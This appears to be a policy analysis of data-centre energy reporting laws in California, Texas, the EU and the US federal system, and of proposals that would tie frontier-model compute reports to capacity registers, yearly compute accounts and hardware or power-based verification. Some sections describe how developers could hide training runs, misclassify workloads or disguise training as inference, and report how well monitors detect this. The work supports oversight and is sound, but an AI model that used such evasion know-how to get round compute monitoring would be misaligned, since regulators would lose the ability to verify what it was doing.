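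The bill was more demanding when Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it in January. It would then have followed the European Union's reporting standards, according to GovTech's *Lawmakers Renew Push to Track Data Center Impacts*. Its threshold was still 500 kilowatts in June, according to *AB 1577* (2026), an analysis by the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications. Successive versions of the bill in CalMatters' *AB 1577* (2026) show that legislators also removed the figures on water use and extended the duty to report from the owner to the owner or operator.

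For now, raising the threshold to 10 megawatts makes little difference to how much frontier training it covers. A 10-megawatt site with the same Blackwell chips as Abilene would need about 174 days to reach 10^26 operations, at 40 per cent utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic. But if chips become as efficient as Epoch AI projects for Google's Omaha site in 2028, a site will need only 8.5 megawatts to reach 10^26 operations in 90 days. A developer could then train a model above the states' compute threshold at a site too small to be covered by AB 1577.

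A bigger limitation is that AB 1577 only covers California. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based there, but the law does not apply to the huge sites they use in Indiana, Texas and Oklahoma. Anthropic's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, already has about 1,000 megawatts of IT power. The National Law Review puts current demand from all of California's data centres at about the same level, rising to 4,500 megawatts by 2040.

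### Duplicate grid applications

Another law in the package, SB 886, addresses developers who apply for power in several places and build in only one. It requires a data centre's grid application to list every application submitted for it in other service territories or jurisdictions. If a company has filed five requests for 500 megawatts each, the Californian utility can see that they may all be for a single project. Utilities elsewhere won't learn about the Californian request unless their own rules require the same disclosure.

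SB 886 also requires a data centre that leaves the grid or falls short of its projected demand to pay a fee that covers at least the lost revenue over a minimum of ten years. A data centre that projected 200 megawatts and used 120 would owe a fee based on the missing 80. The fee will probably do more than the disclosure rule to make requests realistic, because a developer can honestly list five applications and still intend to drop four.

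The California Public Utilities Commission has until 1 January 2028 to adopt the detailed terms. A May 2026 version of the California Legislature's *SB 886* (2026) covered data centres that connect directly to the high-voltage transmission system and have a peak demand of at least 25 megawatts.

Texas passed SB 6, a law on large electricity users, in 2025. It covers new loads of 75 megawatts or more. Applicants must tell the utility if they are pursuing a substantially similar request that might lead them to change, delay or withdraw the current one. They must also pay for studies of the connection and show that they control the site. The grid operator ERCOT has a queue of requests several times its record peak demand. In March 2026 it proposed a similar disclosure rule for its new process of studying large requests in batches.

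These disclosures should make forecasts of data-centre capacity more accurate by reducing double counting. But they don't show who will use the capacity, since the applicant may be a property developer that has no tenant yet.

### Federal orders on large loads

The United States has no single federal rule on how data centres connect to the grid. The Secretary of Energy proposed one in October 2025, with a threshold of 20 megawatts (Power Magazine, *FERC Sets June Deadline to Rewrite Large-Load Grid Rules*). According to the National Law Review, the proposal would have extended the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's (FERC's) jurisdiction to all large loads that connect to the transmission lines FERC regulates.

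FERC took a more cautious approach on 18 June 2026, when it ordered six regional grid operators to justify their existing rules for large loads or propose changes. Mondaq's *FERC Issues Landmark Show Cause Orders On Large Load Interconnection* notes that each region can still choose its own definition of a large load.

The most important of these orders for AI concerns PJM, which runs the grid in a region that includes northern Virginia's "data center alley". PJM expects peak demand to grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, 30 of them from data centres. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) suggests defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site, with peak demand of at least 50 megawatts and a connection above 69 kilovolts. The definition excludes data centres that share a power plant's grid connection,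 which FERC is handling in a separate case.

FERC told PJM to explain why its rules were adequate without several safeguards against speculative requests, including a non-refundable application fee, financial commitments that increase as a request advances, and disclosure of similar requests for the same customer. Speculative requests can delay studies of other projects and distort forecasts. If the demand never arrives, other customers may have to pay for unneeded grid upgrades. Steptoe's *Accelerating Grid Access for Large Loads* describes disclosure of similar requests as a reform that FERC raised in its orders generally.

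The order to PJM also raises the possibility of collecting hourly forecasts and live measurements from large loads, using equipment fast enough to record sudden changes. This would give PJM far more detail than California will get from monthly figures. But PJM would use the data to run the grid, and the order does not provide for sharing it with officials who oversee AI.

FERC's powers are also limited, and it acknowledges that states regulate retail electricity sales and the siting and construction of data centres. In October, it rejected most of a separate PJM plan that would have let PJM cut power to large loads that lacked matching new generation. It found that the plan intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory, according to Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*.

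The grid operators filed their proposed reforms in November. PJM wants to study requests from large loads and power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). FERC's June order had suggested 60 to 90 days for studying a large load. Other operators focused on flexible demand, cost transparency and rules for data centres that bring their own generating capacity. FERC must now decide which of these proposals to accept.

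### The European scheme

The European Union adopted mandatory reporting for data centres well before California. Its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive covers data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power. The first reports were due in September 2024, with later ones due each May. California's threshold of 10 megawatts applies to the whole facility, so at a PUE of 1.25 it equals about 8 megawatts of IT power, 16 times the European threshold.

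Operators report the site's municipality, owner, operator, installed IT power, annual energy use, water consumption, waste heat and use of renewable energy. They must also report the capacity of their servers, using a standard benchmark. This capacity figure comes closer to measuring computing than anything in AB 1577, but the benchmark is designed for general-purpose servers and gives little information about AI chips. It can't show whether a building contains 10,000 H100s or 5,000 newer chips with the same total speed.

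The European Commission publishes combined results for countries and the EU as a whole. Many data centres failed to report in the first round, so a low national total could mean that a country had little capacity or that its operators had not reported. The Commission planned to use the reports to rate data centres' energy performance. The ratings would encourage operators to waste less electricity but would not require them to disclose who used it.

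The EU's AI Act requires developers to document the energy used in training, so the EU collects energy figures for both models and data centres. A model's figure covers one training run, while a data centre's annual total covers the energy used by all its tenants. The data centre's report contains no information linking the two figures.

### Federal surveys and pending bills

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, has started with voluntary surveys. Its pilot covers 196 data-centre operators in Texas, Washington state and the Washington, D.C., area, including northern Virginia. Maksimov's *Information Is Power*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation in June 2026, says the questionnaire covers energy sources, electricity use, servers and cooling. The EIA was also planning a second survey of more facilities,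 covering their size, on-site generation and IT equipment.

The EIA's administrator told senators in April that the pilots would help shape a mandatory national survey. Maksimov points out that this was only a stated intention, with no rule, budget or statutory deadline. A later administrator could drop the idea.

A bill introduced in both houses of Congress would make reporting compulsory. Representatives Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán introduced the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act, H.R. 9183, on 8 June 2026. Senator Ed Markey introduced the Senate version, S. 4727, the next day with four Democratic co-sponsors. A 2024 version would have let companies choose whether to report (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory*, 2026).

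H.R. 9183 would cover any facility or connected group of facilities that houses equipment for training or running AI and has a peak load or rated capacity above 50 megawatts. Including connected groups makes it harder for an operator to avoid the threshold by splitting a campus into smaller buildings. Operators would report to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) every year on the "full range of environmental impacts". The agency would publish everything except confidential commercial information.

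Sites well below the 50-megawatt threshold could already train models covered by the state AI laws, since a 90-day run to 10^26 operations needs only 19 megawatts of the chips used at Abilene. This matters less for the bill's own purpose, because a 40-megawatt data centre uses less electricity than a 60-megawatt one at the same load, whichever has the faster chips.

An operator that failed to file would first get a chance to correct the problem. If its report was still missing six months after the due date, the EPA could impose a penalty based on the size of the facility and the length of the delay. The bill does not set the amount of the penalty or provide additional money to carry out the programme.

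The Data Center Oversight Act, H.R. 10950, is stricter. Representative Eugene Vindman of Virginia introduced it on 29 October. It would require the EIA to collect and publish information on existing and proposed data centres, including their ownership and their energy and water use (Edwards 2026, *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water*). Operators would also have to disclose whether the owners had signed nondisclosure agreements with public officials. Such agreements can keep a large tenant's name out of local planning debates, but disclosing that an agreement exists would not necessarily reveal the name.

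Under H.R. 10950, companies could pay up to $1 million a day for missing, incomplete or misleading reports. A month's delay could cost a data-centre operator $30 million, enough to worry even a large company. New York and Illinois charge AI developers much less, $1,000 a day, for failing to file a disclosure statement.

Neither proposal is likely to pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control the House in the next Congress, which improves the prospects for mandatory reporting there. Even broad support in one chamber may not be enough. In September the House passed a less demanding bill, the Ratepayer Protection Act (H.R. 9340), by 417 votes to 3, but Senate Democrats blocked it, Broadband Breakfast reports. That bill would direct state regulators to consider making data centres above 100 megawatts pay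 for the grid upgrades they need.

### The information each rule collects

The table compares the rules and bills. The column for grid applications combines the requirements in California and Texas with FERC's suggestions for PJM. A dash means that the rule, or the published description of a bill or survey, does not list the item.

| Field | California AB 1577 | EU scheme | Grid applications | EIA pilot | H.R. 9183 and S. 4727 | H.R. 10950 |
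|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Address | Municipality | Requested connection point | Three regions surveyed | – | Existing and proposed sites |
| Rated power | Installed IT capacity | Installed IT power | Requested peak | – | Used for the 50 MW threshold | – |
| Energy used | Monthly figures | Annual figure | Live data suggested for PJM | Yes | Probably, as an environmental impact | Yes |
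| Future load | Estimate at permit stage; peak in grid application | – | Yes | – | – | Covers proposed sites |
| Owner | Owner or operator, defined as whoever runs the site | Owner and operator | Applicant | – | – | Yes |
| Tenant | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Chip type and number | – | Server capacity only | – | General server data | – | – |
| Training or inference | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Public or confidential | Public totals only | Public totals only | Usually public totals only | – | Public, except confidential commercial information | Public |

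To link a site to an AI developer, a regulator would need to know which tenants use it, how much of it each one uses, and when their contracts start and end. To estimate how much training the site could support, it would also need to know the type and number of chips and the share used for training. The energy rules leave out almost all of this information.

Depending on what the missing fields would show, the same power report could fit training times that differ almost tenfold. Suppose AB 1577 reports show a 200-megawatt site running at full capacity. If one developer used the whole site for training on Abilene's chips in 8-bit arithmetic, it could reach 10^26 operations in about 9 days. If the site had H100s working in 16-bit arithmetic and the developer rented only a quarter of them, it would need about 87 days. Both estimates assume 40 per cent utilisation.

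Knowing a data centre's owner or operator can help identify the tenant, who is sometimes named in other documents. TeraWulf, for example, disclosed its Kentucky lease to Anthropic in a securities filing. A regulator with a site's address and operator could look for such a filing and compare its megawatt figure with the site's. But a private landlord may not have to publish its leases, and a lease to a cloud company would not necessarily name the AI developer that rents the chips.

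### Operators and tenants

Energy rules require whoever runs the building to report, which makes sense for counting electricity. AB 1577 defines the "owner or operator" as the person or company that oversees daily operations for the whole data centre, regardless of who rents space or keeps equipment there. The operator of a building with 20 tenants therefore files one report, and the commission doesn't have to add up 20 partial figures.

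Leasing data centres makes it hard to collect information about AI. When Google runs its own models in its own building, one company can know the power draw, the chips and the workload. At a leased site, this information may be split between three companies. The landlord knows how much electricity each tenant uses and how much cooling it needs. A cloud company may own the chips and know which customer is renting them. The AI developer knows whether it is training a model, testing one or serving customers.

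Adding a question about chips or training to the operator's form would not solve this problem. A landlord could truthfully answer that it did not know, and AB 1577 gives it no right to demand the information from tenants. The act directs the commission to allow for delays in getting data from energy suppliers, but has no similar provision for data about computing workloads.

Even a list of a data centre's tenants could be misleading if it left out how much of the power each can use. SpaceX and Anthropic share Colossus 2, and a report that named both but gave only the site's total power would not show how much either could use for training. The split could also change during the year, so an annual snapshot might miss a large training run that used most of the site for two months.

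Maksimov says that only data-centre operators have facility-level data such as AI hardware utilisation and workload types. Companies that run their own sites do have this data, but operators that lease their sites to others probably lack some of it. Her proposal would work more easily for Google's own buildings than for OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all of their computing.

### Separating training from inference

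Maksimov argues that Congress should require AI data centres to report training and inference separately, mainly because they place different demands on the grid. During training, thousands of chips switch in unison between calculating, exchanging data and saving their progress, so a site's demand can jump or fall in less than a second. Inference tends to draw less power and to change more gradually as usage rises and falls during the day.

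Grid operators need to know about these changes because they have to balance supply and demand. If they keep too little generating capacity in reserve, a sudden surge in demand could contribute to a blackout, but if they keep too much, customers pay for power plants they don't need. Sudden drops in demand are also dangerous. In one incident in Virginia, voltage fluctuations caused 60 data centres to disconnect and switch to their own generators, and the grid operator had to cut generation quickly to avoid wider outages.

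The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid, issued its highest-level alert about data centres on 4 May 2026. But data-centre owners do not have to follow its standards, because it wrote them for companies that generate and transmit electricity. Maksimov recommends extending the standards to large loads, whose owners would then have to supply technical models and records of their electricity use.

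She also wants better data for research on energy efficiency. Estimates of the electricity used by a single chatbot query range from 0.24 to about 3 watt-hours, partly because researchers make different assumptions about the model, the chips and the length of the answer. A report published in 2024 found that Google was the only one of 13 major data-centre operators to disclose the electricity use of its AI hardware. Only Meta and Apple regularly reported their data centres' consumption separately from the rest of the company's.

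Her case for the reporting rule does not depend on any view about the dangers of AI, which could make the rule easier to pass. The resulting data would still interest AI regulators. If a developer moved half of a 400-megawatt site from inference to training, total energy use might hardly change, but separate figures for training and inference would show the move clearly.

The two categories would need careful definitions. In reinforcement learning, for example, generating attempts at a task is technically inference, but its purpose is to improve the model. If companies could choose how to classify it, one might report a reinforcement-learning run as mostly inference while another reported the same kind of run as training. Small experiments and research agents can be similarly hard to classify.

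The pattern of a site's power use could provide some independent evidence of training. A grid operator that measured power often enough might be able to tell synchronised training from ordinary inference, though this would be harder at a site that had many tenants or used batteries to smooth its demand. AB 1577's monthly figures are far too coarse for this, since a month of inference with steady demand and a month of training with rapidly changing demand could use the same total energy.

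### Industry's objections

Data-centre companies have long treated detailed information about their electricity use as proprietary. Installed IT capacity is commercially sensitive because a competitor could use a site's monthly figures to see how fast the company was adding equipment. Separate figures for training and inference would be even more sensitive, since they might reveal that the company was developing a large new model.

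Opponents of AB 1577 told a California Assembly committee in March 2026 that detailed monthly reporting would be burdensome and technologically impractical, and would create security risks for critical infrastructure. The burden depends on what information is required. An operator that pays an electricity bill already knows its total energy use, but a landlord would have to ask its tenants about their chips. The enacted law mostly requires information that operators already have, and lets them file it annually.

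Security is a stronger argument against publishing the reports than against filing them with an agency. Anyone can find the largest sites in satellite images, so hiding their addresses would achieve little. But detailed figures on backup generators, batteries and peak loads could help someone plan an attack, so even a confidential database would need good protection. An agency's collection of chip inventories from many companies would also attract thieves and foreign intelligence services.

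Publishing only anonymised totals reduces these risks, and Maksimov recommends this approach for the EIA. But outsiders would then lack the details they need to check a company's claims. The EIA might know that a developer's sites had 800 megawatts of installed equipment, while the public would see only a regional total. In a small region, such as a county with one large data centre, even an anonymised total would reveal that data centre's figures.

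Opponents also complained that AB 1577 singled out their industry and that no other state had the same requirements, GovTech reported. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, warned that California's new laws could push projects to other states, according to the National Law Review. Grid upgrade costs and termination fees under the other laws seem more likely to have that effect than an annual form. But if reporting does discourage companies from building in California, a national rule like the one in H.R. 10950 would remove that reason to build in another state.

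## Proposals for connecting model reports with capacity reports

An AI regulator can learn that a developer trained a model above a threshold, and an energy regulator can learn how much equipment a building holds, but neither report shows which models were trained in which building. Lawmakers could respond by changing which developers must report, by collecting capacity figures in a register, or by requiring developers to account for a whole year of computing.

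### A lower compute threshold with a company-size test

The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), published in June, proposed a new test. The rules would apply to a developer whose models take more than 10^25 operations to train and that either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The compute threshold matches the EU's and is a tenth of the states'. The spending test closes a gap in the state laws by applying the full duties to an investor-funded laboratory with no sales once it spends enough. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill introduced in July, would cover such a laboratory less fully. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the bill, explains that any developer above 10^26 operations would have to submit basic reports. Developers would need a safety framework and a yearly audit only if they also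 had $50 million in revenue and had spent $1 billion on AI development over 36 months. The top tier, with thresholds of $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, would contain roughly five companies.

Anthropic's framework would reveal more about models than the state laws do. Developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, covering every model they offer to outsiders and any substantially riskier model they use internally. One model trained with more than 10^25 operations would be enough to bring its developer under the framework. Even if McCandlish is right that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, Anthropic's risk reports would have to cover them.

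The framework would add almost no information about capacity. It doesn't call for data on chips, sites or power, and it would bar outside evaluators from disclosing a model's cost or size. The lower threshold also makes a filing weaker evidence of a developer's capacity, because a 90-day run of 10^25 operations needs only about 5 megawatts of H100s, compared with 48 megawatts for 10^26 operations.

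The extra cost would be small for the companies in scope, since they all have large revenue or a large research budget. At Heim and Koessler's rental price, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million, so the size test would be the main thing keeping small firms out.

The main problem is that the new threshold would also become outdated. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, lowering the threshold tenfold offsets about two years of progress. Anthropic anticipates this and recommends a yearly review of the criteria. It also says a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense.

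In October, Anthropic gave members of Congress a draft bill based on the framework. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the bill as an early, private draft. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

### Covering companies instead of models

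In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued for leaving out the compute threshold. Their sample wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the $1 billion figure as an illustration, and mention spending on computing alone as another possible test. A company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research could pay for more than 140 runs of 10^25 operations each, so a law that covers it by spending may not need a compute threshold.

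Ball and Ramakrishnan argue, in part, that training compute is becoming harder to define. Training runs fail and restart from a saved copy, so lawmakers have to decide whether to count the repeated work twice. If models start to learn continuously after release, running a model and training it will overlap. A developer might also use a model above the threshold to discover a better design, then train a successor that stays below it. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that states will answer these questions differently, and that developers will arrange their training to suit the answers.

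They also cite OpenAI's turn to reasoning models, which had just begun when California's governor vetoed an earlier AI bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. The company's o1-mini, a much smaller version of o1, outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding but would almost certainly have fallen below the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations.

Some risks come from how a developer operates rather than from any one model. A developer might fail to protect a valuable training method from theft, or run hundreds of small models together on one task. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, where a change in the firm's conduct can quickly make a safe product dangerous. They contrast this with medicines, which regulators approve one by one because a drug doesn't change after it leaves the factory.

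A company-based rule could require regular reports on whatever a developer is training, storing or running, without anyone having to decide when an altered model becomes a new one. These reports could readily include the developer's total computing capacity, because nobody would have to assign each chip to a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't propose capacity reporting. They leave the duties open, with options ranging from basic transparency to oversight as close as nuclear plants receive.

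A spending test looks workable. *The FRONTIER Act* already defines the spending it would count, which includes training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, apparently however the company accounts for them. A developer could try to split its spending among several companies, but Ball and Ramakrishnan note that banking and labour law already have tests for firms under common control. They expect such splitting to be obvious because the industry has so few large developers.

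Supporters of compute thresholds made their main arguments before this paper appeared. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (2024) called them the best available tool for reducing the burden of AI regulation, because they exempt everyone who doesn't train very large models. Heim and Koessler valued training compute as a first filter that a developer can apply before a model exists. A $1 billion spending test also exempts small firms, and a company can forecast its budget about as easily as its training runs, so neither argument defeats the proposal.

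A better reply is that the law could miss capable developers that spend less. At Heim and Koessler's price of $70 million per run, a company could spend $900 million on computing, train 12 models with 10^26 operations each, and stay outside the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may cover too little if dangerous capabilities spread to firms well behind the frontier, and admit that they have no very good answer. They discuss a compromise in which training one model above a compute threshold brings the whole company under the law. The states already use training compute to identify developers, but they apply many of the resulting duties to individual models.

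No threshold is likely to last. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what should attract scrutiny and what officials can measure. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that any legal definition of frontier AI must be open to change, whichever measure it uses. Spending thresholds probably need fewer changes than compute thresholds, since companies change more slowly than training methods. But Anthropic's quarterly spending on computing is already about ten times the proposed annual trigger of $1 billion, so that amount may soon be an ordinary research budget.

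### A confidential register of clusters and planned capacity

A register would have an entry for each large cluster, listing its address, operator, power capacity, chips, network connections and tenants, and any expansion the owner planned. The Commerce Department's abandoned 2024 rule is the nearest American precedent for the cluster entries, and California's AB 1577 collects some of the power figures. Maksimov's proposed national survey is for grid planning and is not a register of chips.

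Legislators would first have to set a minimum size for the sites a disclosure register covers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, three of which would license or monitor computing clusters above a certain size. One sets the threshold at 16 H100s, and the others at 10^17 and 10^18 operations per second. Assuming 1.5 kilowatts per chip and 16-bit arithmetic, these correspond to about 24 kilowatts, 150 kilowatts and 1.5 megawatts of facility power. The thresholds are low because the proposals aim to stop prohibited training. A disclosure register could use a much higher one, such as AB 1577's 10 megawatts, enough for about 6,700 H100s. It would also need an alternative threshold in operations per second, because more efficient chips would gradually let capable sites fall below the power threshold.

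Planned capacity needs its own fields, which could record whether the owner had bought the land, signed a power contract, started construction and ordered chips. If every project had a permanent ID number, OpenAI, its cloud supplier and its landlord could each report the same building without adding it to the national total three times.

On a sensible form for a leased site, the landlord would report the power capacity, the chip owner would report the number and type of chips, and the developer would report its share of the site and the dates of its contract. For example, the entry for a 300-megawatt site might list 200,000 H100s, with one developer renting three-quarters of them from March. The regulator could then calculate that the developer could train a model with 10^26 operations there in about 19 days, assuming 40 per cent utilisation.

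Maksimov's history of American energy statistics gives a reason to connect model reports with capacity reports before a crisis. When Arab oil producers imposed their embargo in 1973, the government depended on voluntary reports from energy companies. It had no credible figures on the shortage, and members of the public doubted that the shortage was real. Congress responded by creating a federal agency to collect the data, and in 1976 it established the office that became the Energy Information Administration. A dispute over a dangerous AI project could likewise leave officials with only the developer's account of how much computing power it had.

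Even a complete register would show very little about what a developer had done with its capacity, only what it could do. The register would be most informative about smaller developers, new entrants and unannounced capacity, because an entry as large as two gigawatts would be consistent with almost any training run.

### A yearly account of computing use

A developer could instead start with all the computing available to it during a year, owned or rented, and divide that among its uses. Researchers studying arms-control-style agreements for AI call a similar method "compute accounting". In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) describe how a data-centre operator could use it to show that it had not secretly done a large training run. The operator would prove what most of its chips were doing, leaving too little unexplained chip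 time for the forbidden run.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set the ideal at 100 per cent of computing use. One of their methods converts a declared workload into chip time:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (maximum operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

They recommend assuming a high utilisation, because a low one lets a developer claim that a run occupied more chips than it did.

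#### A worked example

Suppose a developer has data centres filled with H100s, with 2 gigawatts of facility power energised for 365 days. That is 730 gigawatt-days of capacity, or about 11.7 billion chip-hours. The developer reports one training run of 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the states' threshold.

At 40 per cent utilisation, a gigawatt of H100s takes 4.3 days to perform 10^26 operations, so the run used about 13 gigawatt-days, or 1.8 per cent of the year's capacity. At 50 per cent utilisation the share falls to 1.4 per cent, and with Abilene's chips running 8-bit arithmetic it would be about 0.7 per cent. Someone who read only the model report would know nothing about the other 717 gigawatt-days, enough for about 165 runs of 10^26 operations.

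The table shows how the developer might fill in the rest. All the figures are invented.

| Use | Gigawatt-days | Share of year | Records an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported training run | 13 | 1.8% | Training logs, saved copies of the model, a partial repeat of the run |
| Experiments and abandoned runs | 220 | 30.1% | Job-scheduling records, internal budgets |
| Generating training data | 45 | 6.2% | Model logs, stored data |
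| Internal research agents | 75 | 10.3% | Agent logs, staff and project accounts |
| Inference for customers | 255 | 34.9% | Tokens processed, customer bills |
| Idle time | 90 | 12.3% | Electricity meters, maintenance records |
| Unexplained | 32 | 4.4% | – |
| Total | 730 | 100% | Suppliers' invoices, chip inventories, grid contracts |

The line for research agents would supply the figure on automated AI research that California's expert panel asked for in November.

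An auditor could test several lines against information from outside the computing department. Suppose the developer's customers used 10^16 tokens during the year on a model with 200 billion active parameters. At two operations per parameter for each token, this would require 4 × 10^27 operations. To perform them using 255 gigawatt-days of energy, the chips would need an average utilisation of 27 per cent. An auditor might find that reasonable, but a result of 3 per cent would suggest that the developer had included some other activity in the inference line, or had left chips waiting for customers and should have reported them as idle.

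An auditor can use electricity meters to check claims of idle time. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) reports that a facility draws 20 to 25 per cent of its full power when most of its chips are idle. If the developer's active capacity drew 80 per cent of its rated power on average, its account would imply about 12.8 terawatt-hours of electricity for the year. If it falsely claimed 300 gigawatt-days of idle time instead of 90, the expected figure would fall to about 10 terawatt-hours, well below the meter reading. That gap is far too large to blame on a faulty meter. It would give the auditor good reason to question the developer, although it would not show what the hidden activity was.

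#### How much remains hidden

The unexplained 4.4 per cent is enough chip time for seven models at the states' threshold. To prove it had done no other run of 10^26 operations, this developer would have to explain at least 99.4 per cent of its capacity, or more than 99.7 per cent with Abilene's chips. Few companies could classify their activities that precisely.

The auditor could rule out much larger runs more easily. A hidden run of 10^27 operations would need about 43 gigawatt-days, which is more than the unexplained energy in the account. Scher and Thiergart also suggest excluding some chips without finding out what they were used for. If the connections between a group of chips are too slow for large-scale training, the operator can show that those chips could not have been part of a large run.

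Misclassification would be harder to prevent. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that rules for counting a model's compute should include discarded branches of training and repeated calculations, because otherwise developers could leave out much of their work. A yearly account solves that problem because it must include every chip-hour, but companies would be tempted to report work under the least sensitive category. A company facing a cap on automated research would prefer to report its agents' work as ordinary inference.

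The cost of reporting would depend on how much detail the rules required. A large developer presumably already tracks its chips, since it has to decide which teams get them and which cloud bills to pay. Dividing a year's chip use into seven broad lines should therefore cost little compared with a computing budget of billions of dollars. Recording the purpose of every small job, in categories chosen by a regulator, would require new software and cause many disputes about borderline cases.

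### How well investigators can check the figures

Existing compute thresholds depend on developers' own reports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that none of the regimes it examined had an independent technical way to check reported training compute or confirm that a developer had disclosed every relevant run.

#### Records from the chips

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes placing a secure processor beside each future AI chip to attach a "receipt" to everything the chip produced. Each receipt would record how many operations had gone into that result, including those behind any earlier results it depended on. An auditor could trace the receipts back to the start of training and add up the operations without counting any work twice. The total would be almost exactly the figure needed to check a model against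 a compute threshold. However, this remains a proposal, and the millions of chips already in data centres lack the processor.

Today's chips report their power use, temperature and activity. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) summarises a 2026 study in which Rahman and Tajdari used these readings to recognise training with 98 per cent accuracy across nine types of chip. Detection fell to 43 per cent for the most difficult disguise they tried. The readings are also hard to trust because the operator controls the software that reports them.

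#### Power measurements

An outside investigator could avoid that software by measuring the electricity directly. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy on models that were not in its training data. It could identify training mainly because the chip's periodic updates to the model's parameters produce a distinctive pattern in the current.

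Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training disguised as inference. An improved classifier caught at least 99 per cent of the disguised training for three of their four methods, and 48 to 88 per cent for the fourth. An additional rule raised detection for the fourth method to at least 98 per cent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent compared with ordinary full training.

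Kimpson recorded the operator's declared work on the same kind of chip, then flagged anything that looked different, instead of teaching a system to recognise training. The system flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training. In continuous monitoring it detected all 188 hidden episodes, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The monitor can fail, sometimes without warning, if the original recording is incomplete or an operator has tampered with it.

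These results are impressive for a single chip in a laboratory. Kimpson used a model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by frontier standards, and the largest model in Gargiulo and Kulp's test had 21 billion. Kimpson's one false alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate, but if every H100 in the 2-gigawatt example produced false alarms as often as Kimpson's did, investigators would receive about 150,000 an hour. They would have to monitor a random sample of chips and look for patterns across it.

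A meter for a whole site would be much simpler to install. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) develops a method for detecting the regular rhythm of a dominant training run in a data centre's total power draw. The paper uses simulated data because real measurements were not available, so the method's accuracy at an actual site is unknown. The method also looks for one dominant run, whereas much of the computing in the example went to small experiments.

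#### Evaluators inside the company

On-site evaluators can check things that a power meter can't, such as why a team started a job and whether a line in the account matches the project's records. METR's months inside Anthropic showed that a company can give outsiders this kind of access. But on-site evaluators have no tested accuracy figures comparable to those for power measurements, and they still depend on the company to tell them where its records are.

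Anthropic's framework would give evaluators unredacted risk reports, access to the most capable models and reasonable answers to relevant questions. It doesn't expressly give them chip inventories or job records, both of which they would need to audit a yearly account.

Evaluators also have to be independent. CNA reports that Anthropic's draft bill would let developers choose and pay their evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Zvi objects that the government's only source of information inside a laboratory might be an evaluator the laboratory picked. In its framework, Anthropic acknowledges the danger of "evaluator shopping" and suggests assigning evaluators at random in high-stakes cases. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company was still considering how to prevent the practice.

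### Secrecy, security and firms that rent out computing

Developers have good reason to keep the yearly account confidential. A competitor that saw the share of computing used for experiments rise from 30 to 45 per cent might guess that a new training method was working. Developers have less reason to hide broad annual shares, since Anthropic has told investors that most of its computing goes to research and development. A regulator could receive exact figures and publish rounded ones a year later, leaving out individual projects.

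Fast power measurements raise a different privacy problem. Researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover details of the models running on them, so an auditor's sensor could expose the developer's secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their classifier worked almost as well when they cut the number of measurements by a factor of 256. A regulator should therefore use the slowest sensor that works, and could process the data on site instead of sending it elsewhere.

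The agency that kept a national register could limit the damage from a theft of the register by leaving out details it didn't need, such as floor plans and backup power layouts. It could also store developers' names separately from data-centre addresses, although officials would have to combine the two for the register to be useful.

Companies that only rent out computing would bear very different burdens under the four proposals. Anthropic's framework would not cover them unless they also developed large models. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test would also exclude them, since money spent on a data centre for someone else's model does not count as AI research spending. A register would require reports from landlords and cloud companies, even if they had no say in what their customers trained. A yearly account would only require them to confirm how many chip-hours each developer had rented, a figure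 that should already appear on the bill.

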